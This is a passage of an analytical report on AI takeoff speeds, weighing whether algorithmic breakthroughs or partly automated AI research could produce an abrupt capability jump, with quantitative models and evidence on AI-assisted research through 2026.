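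Big laboratories now try many ideas at considerable scale, so Yudkowsky's objection applies less to them than to a small group with an unfashionable method. It is easy to imagine such a group getting an increase of this size, because a laboratory or investor could give it access to an existing data centre.

Greenblatt and Mallen suggest that a large advance in algorithms could start a period of fast progress in which many easy improvements become available, and they mention o1 and o3 as a possible precedent. They also discuss how far AI could advance before chip production has to expand greatly. When they wrote, AI chips took up only around 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, so converting all of it to AI would have increased the supply of AI chips almost sevenfold without new factories. That share has probably risen since, leaving less to convert.

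A new method might also run poorly on existing chips. Developers designed those chips to multiply large matrices, which is most of what current neural networks do, and an algorithm modelled on the brain might need different operations. Byrnes expects enough chips to exist for hundreds of millions of AI systems that think as well and as fast as a person, but this depends on his very low estimate of how much computing power each one would need.

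### From discovery to effect

Even a method with an enormous gain goes through several stages before it affects the economy.

| Stage | How long it might take | Effect on a jump | If no retraining is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prototype | No reliable estimate | Makes it smoother if weak versions are useful | Still necessary |
| Tests at larger scale | No reliable estimate | Makes it smoother inside the laboratory | Much shorter |
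| Full training run | Months for leading models; a couple of weeks in Byrnes's scenario | Can make it more abrupt | Skipped |
| Chips to run the new AI | Little delay with existing chips; a long one if new factories are necessary | Makes it smoother if each answer is expensive | Still necessary |
| Changes to workflows | Up to a year for tasks that AI can "readily perform", by Davidson's definition | Makes it smoother | Still necessary |

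Ten months passed between OpenAI's reported prototype of o1 and the public preview. This is a useful measure of how long the first three stages can take at a leading laboratory, although OpenAI may have been able to release the preview sooner.

A method whose benefits depend on scale may show little value in small prototypes, so larger tests matter more. According to the reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, these larger tests can often use several orders of magnitude less compute than a leading training run. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a test with a thousandth of the compute would use 10^23 FLOP. The laboratory would learn about the method gradually through a series of such tests, while the public might see only the last result.

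The length of a training run depends on how many chips it uses. Josephson puts the final run of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take 58 days on 2,000 chips, or about six days on 20,000 if the work could be divided perfectly. Redwood Research expects training runs to stop getting longer and perhaps get shorter, because algorithms have been improving faster. This makes sense, since a laboratory can't easily use methods it discovers halfway through a long run.

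Large training runs can make steady progress look abrupt, because developers save up improvements for the next run. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If a laboratory trained a new model every three months, effective compute would rise by a factor of about 1.9 between models. If it trained one every 18 months, the factor would be about 50. The average rate of progress is the same, but on the slower schedule the public would see nothing for a year and a half and then a much better model. On that schedule, a breakthrough found at a random time would also wait nine months on average for the next run, unless the laboratory started one early.

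Some improvements need no new training run because they work on models that already exist. Greenblatt and Mallen count prompting, tools and scaffolding as software progress. Scaffolding is a program that calls a model repeatedly, gives it access to other software and keeps track of the task. Anyone with access to a large model could try chain-of-thought prompting the same day researchers described it. An improvement of this kind could reach millions of users in weeks and require few new chips.

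Changing prompts and scaffolding is the fastest way to put a discovery to use, but its maximum gain may also be the smallest, because it can only use abilities the model already has at least in part. Chain-of-thought prompting was a weaker forerunner of reasoning models, as Christiano would have predicted. Further training of an existing model takes longer than changing a prompt but much less time than training a new model.

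Once a method is ready, chips and workflows can further delay its use. If a method made every answer 100 times longer, a laboratory with the same chips could sell only a hundredth as many answers. The laboratory might then reserve the method for its most valuable work, such as its own research, and extend it to ordinary users as costs fell.

Christiano expects deployment to get faster as AI improves. Current systems are slow to deploy, very powerful ones would be quick, and there should be systems in between that take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and bureaucracy cause most of the delay. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients don't get it any sooner, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. On his view, AI could improve a great deal without much economic effect until it was powerful enough to get around these obstacles.

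Byrnes doubts there would be any deployment before superintelligence. A project that needs so little compute wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips, and an engineer who could spend a month preparing a product could spend it making the AI much better instead. If he is right, the last two stages slow the jump's effect on the rest of the economy but not the jump in capability itself. But this depends on his estimates of how much compute and research are needed. A method that needed a large data centre would have investors and customers who would probably want to use the early versions.

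### What each side expects to see first

Christiano makes the clearest prediction. As quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, many times the usual rate. If he is right, weaker versions of a method should also have many paying customers, and competitors should have similar products, before the method automates most of the remaining work.

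Yudkowsky expects the world economy to stay close to its trend until very powerful AI arrives. He thinks people will be able to point in hindsight to earlier systems that used most of the same ideas, but those systems may not have earned much money or attracted much attention. He also expects research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale, so outsiders would have little warning.

Byrnes predicts even fewer signs. The new kind of AI would still be obscure and less useful than language models two years or less before superintelligence, though perhaps with some profitable uses in robotics. The important work would appear in papers and public code from researchers who experiment with toy models. He also expects language models to remain unable to carry out very ambitious projects alone, however much their developers improve them.

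This last prediction is the easiest to test. If language models began to build large companies without human help, the main reason to expect a different kind of algorithm would disappear. If they stopped improving well short of that, it would give some support both to Byrnes's view and to the view that the remaining work is simply hard. A lack of impressive brain-like systems is very weak evidence either way, because he expects them to look unimpressive until shortly before the end of their development.

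AI Impacts would treat a substantial jump in recent AI progress as evidence for further jumps, provided that people had already been working to improve the quantity that jumped. It calls a jump substantial if it puts progress at least ten years ahead of trend. Reasoning models partly meet these conditions. Developers had already been trying hard to raise general capability, and the new method put it ahead of its trend, but by less than ten years.

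The history of reasoning models also shows how little warning a worse version of an algorithm might give of a better one. Anyone could use chain-of-thought prompts more than two years before o1, but few could have known which of the many prompting tricks of the time would lead to a new kind of model. Even if Christiano is right that a weaker version will come first, forecasters could fail to recognise it.

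## Does partly automated research find breakthroughs sooner?

Partly automated research probably does find breakthroughs sooner, but that alone doesn't make a jump more likely. If AI speeds up research on algorithms, the next discovery like the Transformer should come sooner, but so should ordinary improvements, and a breakthrough stands out less when other progress is also fast. Much depends on whether AI helps as much with rare large discoveries as with frequent small ones. By late 2026 there was decent evidence that it helps with small ones, but almost none that it helps with large ones.

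### Two effects of faster research

Suppose large breakthroughs arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and AI makes research $s$ times as fast. The chance of at least one breakthrough within $T$ years is then

$$1 - e^{-\lambda s T}$$

Language models have had one clear breakthrough in about a decade, which suggests a $\lambda$ of 0.1 per year. The chance of a breakthrough within three years is then 26% at the normal speed of research and 45% at twice that speed. In this model, the chance depends only on the total amount of research, so it is also 45% if research speeds up steadily from normal speed to three times that over the three years.

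One breakthrough in ten years is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from one breakthrough in 400 years to more than five in a decade, so the chance of another within three years could be anywhere from 1% to 81%. The estimate also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Counting reasoning models as a second one, despite their smaller gain of about 10x, doubles the estimated rate, which changes the result as much as doubling the speed of research.

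Faster research also makes each breakthrough worth fewer years of progress. At the pace assumed earlier, with algorithms improving 3x a year and training compute growing 5x, a 60x gain is worth about 18 months of progress. If AI doubles the speed of research, algorithms improve 9x a year, effective compute grows 45x, and the same gain is worth only 13 months.

| Speed of research | Chance of a breakthrough within 3 years | Value of a 60x gain | Time for ordinary progress to cross 4 OOMs | Chance of a breakthrough in that time |
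|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26% | 18 months | 3.4 years | 29% |
| 2x | 45% | 13 months | 2.4 years | 38% |
| 5x | 78% | 7 months | 1.3 years | 48% |
| 10x | 95% | 4 months | 9 months | 52% |

The last column matters most here, since a breakthrough can complete automation only if it arrives before ordinary progress does so. Making research ten times as fast raises the chance of a breakthrough arriving in time from 29% to 52%. No speed could raise it above 57%, because faster research speeds up ordinary progress almost as much as it speeds up discoveries.

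All of this assumes that AI speeds up every kind of discovery equally. If it made only ordinary improvements arrive five times as fast, the chance of a jump would fall from 29% to 12%. If it sped up only breakthroughs by that much, the chance would rise to 82%.

### Work that AI can't do

The tasks left to people limit research, just as they limit output in the wider economy. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a case at Anthropic, where Claude produced so much code that human review became the constraint.

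*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better AI can speed up research. It can do more work per chip, or take over tasks that previously only people could do. If people still have to do 40% of the tasks, an advance that only makes AI ten times cheaper to run leaves that share unchanged, and human work soon limits the speed of research. An advance that cuts the share to 20% raises the speed of research from 2.5 times its level without AI to 5 times, even if AI only matches people on the tasks it has taken over.

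An early breakthrough that gives AI a new ability could speed up later research considerably more than one that only saves compute, even if researchers estimate the same compute-equivalent gain for both.

### Computation for experiments

Researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a laboratory suddenly had ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, the effect would depend on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula for this:

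$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $F$ is effective research effort, $K$ is compute for research, $L$ is the amount of thinking that people and AI do, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The important number is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute. When it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example through better designs and smaller trials. When it is below 1, extra thinking raises research effort only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. The next table keeps compute fixed and gives thinking and compute equal weight.

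| $\sigma$ | Research effort with 10x as much thinking | With 100x as much |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute between 2014 and 2024, as it became much cheaper relative to researchers. In the simplest version of the estimate, each 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with 2.58% more compute per employee, which makes $\sigma$ 2.58.

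But the leading models also grew enormously, so an experiment of realistic size needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. Counting experiments near the size of the leading models, instead of raw compute, lowered the estimate to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

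The data are too poor to choose between these. There are only 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if it was equally wrong every year. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, the estimate based on experiments could be very wrong.

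If $\sigma$ is below 1, the software feedback loop can produce runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips only if each advance makes the next one so much easier that a constant team of people would eventually produce it by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

The need for experiments probably limits breakthroughs more than it limits refinements, since the largest known gains came from methods that work best at large scale. Josephson concludes that the speed of a takeoff depends on how easily AI systems can find more such methods. However, his evidence leaves out prompting and reinforcement learning, where researchers can often experiment on smaller models. Reasoning models came from that area, so they may be a better precedent for a breakthrough that AI could find with little compute.

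Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of scale dependence, in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Suppose both are 10, so capability is 100. If AI researchers raise $A$ to 100 on the same chips, capability stays at 100, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the new algorithms. If the laboratory then gets ten times as many chips, capability rises to 10,000. Compute rose only tenfold, but capability rose a hundredfold. In a world like this, faster research would build up a stock of methods that nobody could use yet, and the jump would come when a new data centre opened, possibly long after the discoveries.

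They also suggest that the historical pattern may be misleading. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing budgets made those methods worth looking for. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs.

### Choosing what to try

Davidson thinks perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. If that's right, AI could make thousands of other employees more productive without breakthroughs becoming much more frequent.

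Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 20 large experiments a year on unproven ideas, and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing a breakthrough. It would find one breakthrough a decade on average. The rate would stay the same if AI wrote the code for all 20 experiments in an afternoon or suggested another thousand ideas of the same quality, because the laboratory could still test only 20 ideas a year. To double the rate, AI would have to halve the computation each experiment needs, so that the laboratory could run 40 a year, or choose ideas that are twice as likely to work.

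Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and choosing a good next step in a project seems easier than recognising an idea that will change the whole field.

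Outside studies of AI's research ability have had mixed results. Si and colleagues (2025) found that experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with human ones, while Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in AI's research taste and execution.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, where checking an idea means training models. The Transformer, which produced the largest known gain, was a new architecture, so on this view AI would help less with that kind of work.

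Rapid progress on the easy parts can also stall. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts one of them to 5 units. The total falls from 100 units to 55, a gain of 1.8x, but even if that step needed no compute at all, the gain would only be 2x. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and for a few months it might be hard to distinguish from the start of much larger gains.

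On the other hand, an AI that is only trying to raise benchmark scores could discover a far more general improvement, such as an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating a model while people use it. Such a discovery could extend progress from narrow research tasks to much of the other work that AI can't yet do.

### Diminishing returns

As researchers use up the easy ideas, each further improvement takes more work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, summarises this in one number, the returns parameter $r$, which is how many times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If $r$ is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as good.

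To explain why $r$ matters, they first consider AI that does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose the chips can run one AI, which writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, so progress is slowing down. Progress speeds up when $r$ is above 1, which means that each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

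In general, each doubling takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the last. In the next table, the first doubling takes a month, as Eth and Davidson assume for illustration.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Gain in the first year | Time for a 10,000x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 13x | Over 800 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 46x | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | About 4,100x | 13 months |
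| 1.4 | 0.82 | Over 10,000x | 5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | Over 10,000x | 3.4 months |

Davidson's best guess is that the effective FLOP gap is 10,000x. If $r$ is 1.4 and there are no other delays, ordinary improvements could close the gap in five months, so a strong enough feedback loop wouldn't need a breakthrough. If $r$ is 0.7, the first year would still bring a lot of progress, but the loop would then weaken, and closing the rest of the gap soon might require a breakthrough.

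Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas are 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for Boolean satisfiability.

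Eth and Davidson think these numbers leave out a lot. Improvements after training multiply the gains from training, which could double $r$, and new capabilities could double it again. So their best guess for $r$ is about 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson then lower their range for $r$ to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. Researchers had more compute every year the data covers, so some of the improvement in algorithms may have come from larger and more numerous experiments. Each new scale of hardware also gave researchers new, easy discoveries to make. Eth and Davidson place $r$ nearer the bottom of the range if progress requires large experiments, and nearer the top if prompting and similar methods can achieve a lot.

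The estimate of 1.4 comes from data, but the adjustments to it are mostly judgement and greatly affect the result. Across the final range of estimates, a 10,000x gain could take more than 800 years or less than four months. That range is too wide to support a confident forecast in either direction.

All of this also assumes that AI does the whole job of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues work out a similar condition for the current situation, in which it does part of the job. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and ask how much each extra point has to raise research productivity before progress accelerates without more people or chips:

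$$\text{return to research} \times \text{productivity gain per point} \times 6.5 > 1$$

The return to research, which plays the same role as $r$, is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The 6.5 measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. The productivity gain per point therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

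The estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, AI had no clear positive effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required staff to become more than nine times as productive.

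Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold figure, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x, which would be 2% to 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms improve 10x a year instead of 3x, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and make the generous 9% enough. But research effort may be growing much faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

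Training time is another limit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, and that the length of each cycle of AI improving AI is crucial. If every new generation of AI researchers takes two months to train, there can be only six generations a year, however fast each one thinks. A laboratory could shorten the cycle by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. Eth and Davidson point out that if training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

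Davidson tried to account for most of these limits in March 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he estimated that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one. If effective compute normally grows 15x a year, three years of progress is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, which is most of his best-guess gap. But his estimate applies once AI can do the work of top researchers with little human direction, so it doesn't cover research that is only partly automated.

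### How much AI was helping by 2026

AI companies supply most of the evidence on how far they have automated their own research. They tend to report how much work AI does or how much they spend on it, which are easier to measure than how much sooner they make the next discovery.

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to almost the maximum fifteen months later. This skill is useful for a research assistant, but reproducing published results doesn't show that a model can make new discoveries.

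Anthropic also says that the lines of code its engineers add per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its staff estimate that their productivity rose only about fourfold. Neither number measures how fast Anthropic's algorithms improved. A team could write eight times as much code and still wait just as long for the result of a training run.

Use of AI agents at OpenAI has grown quickly. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison discusses on his blog (Willison (2026)). Willison guesses that the last surge came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew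 100-fold in the six months to July.

This spending suggests researchers find the agents valuable, since the same chips could have run experiments instead. But agents left working all night on a hopeless idea add as much to total spending as agents used well.

If AI had already doubled the pace of research, the speedup should also show up in the capabilities of new models. But the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no clear sign of a further acceleration up to June 2026. This doesn't prove that AI contributed little, because progress might otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. The heaviest spending, from the summer of 2026, also came too late to have much effect on these scores.

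Forecasters thought a large effect was possible but unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%.

### What AI has discovered so far

AI systems have improved the way developers build AI, but the known improvements are small refinements. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent based on a language model, discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.01. A 1% saving is valuable to a company that spends billions of dollars on training, but it would take around 230 such improvements, each on top of the last, to produce a tenfold gain.

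AI has also helped design new architectures. Eth and Davidson noted in March 2025 that GPT-4 could do this, but they knew of no case where this had improved the leading models.

METR has compared AI and human researchers more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 small improvements, which works out at an average of about 4% each. Every 1% took roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500, and most of that time went into ideas that failed.

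METR then had six AI models work on the same problem, starting from the very fast March 2026 version, with a budget of up to $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people's returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from single runs, and the model in the contest is so small that the improvements they found may not carry over to a large one.

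In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and then someone else has to pick the rest. If this comparison is right, a laboratory that starts using agents could see a burst of improvements and wrongly conclude that research has become permanently faster. A taller robot could reach more apples, though, so each new model might bring another burst.

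This test is much weaker evidence about breakthroughs. A $10,000 budget can't pay for the experiments that might reveal a new method's advantage at large scale, and people can contribute to the speedrun without inventing anything as important as the Transformer. A laboratory could also have made a larger discovery with AI's help and kept it secret.

Still, the known discoveries are all refinements. If AI mainly speeds up refinements, partly automated research makes a jump less likely, because ordinary progress would cover more of the gap before anyone found the next breakthrough. That could change if AI became much better at choosing which ideas to test among those that take a lot of compute, since even a laboratory with no extra chips would then find large improvements more often.
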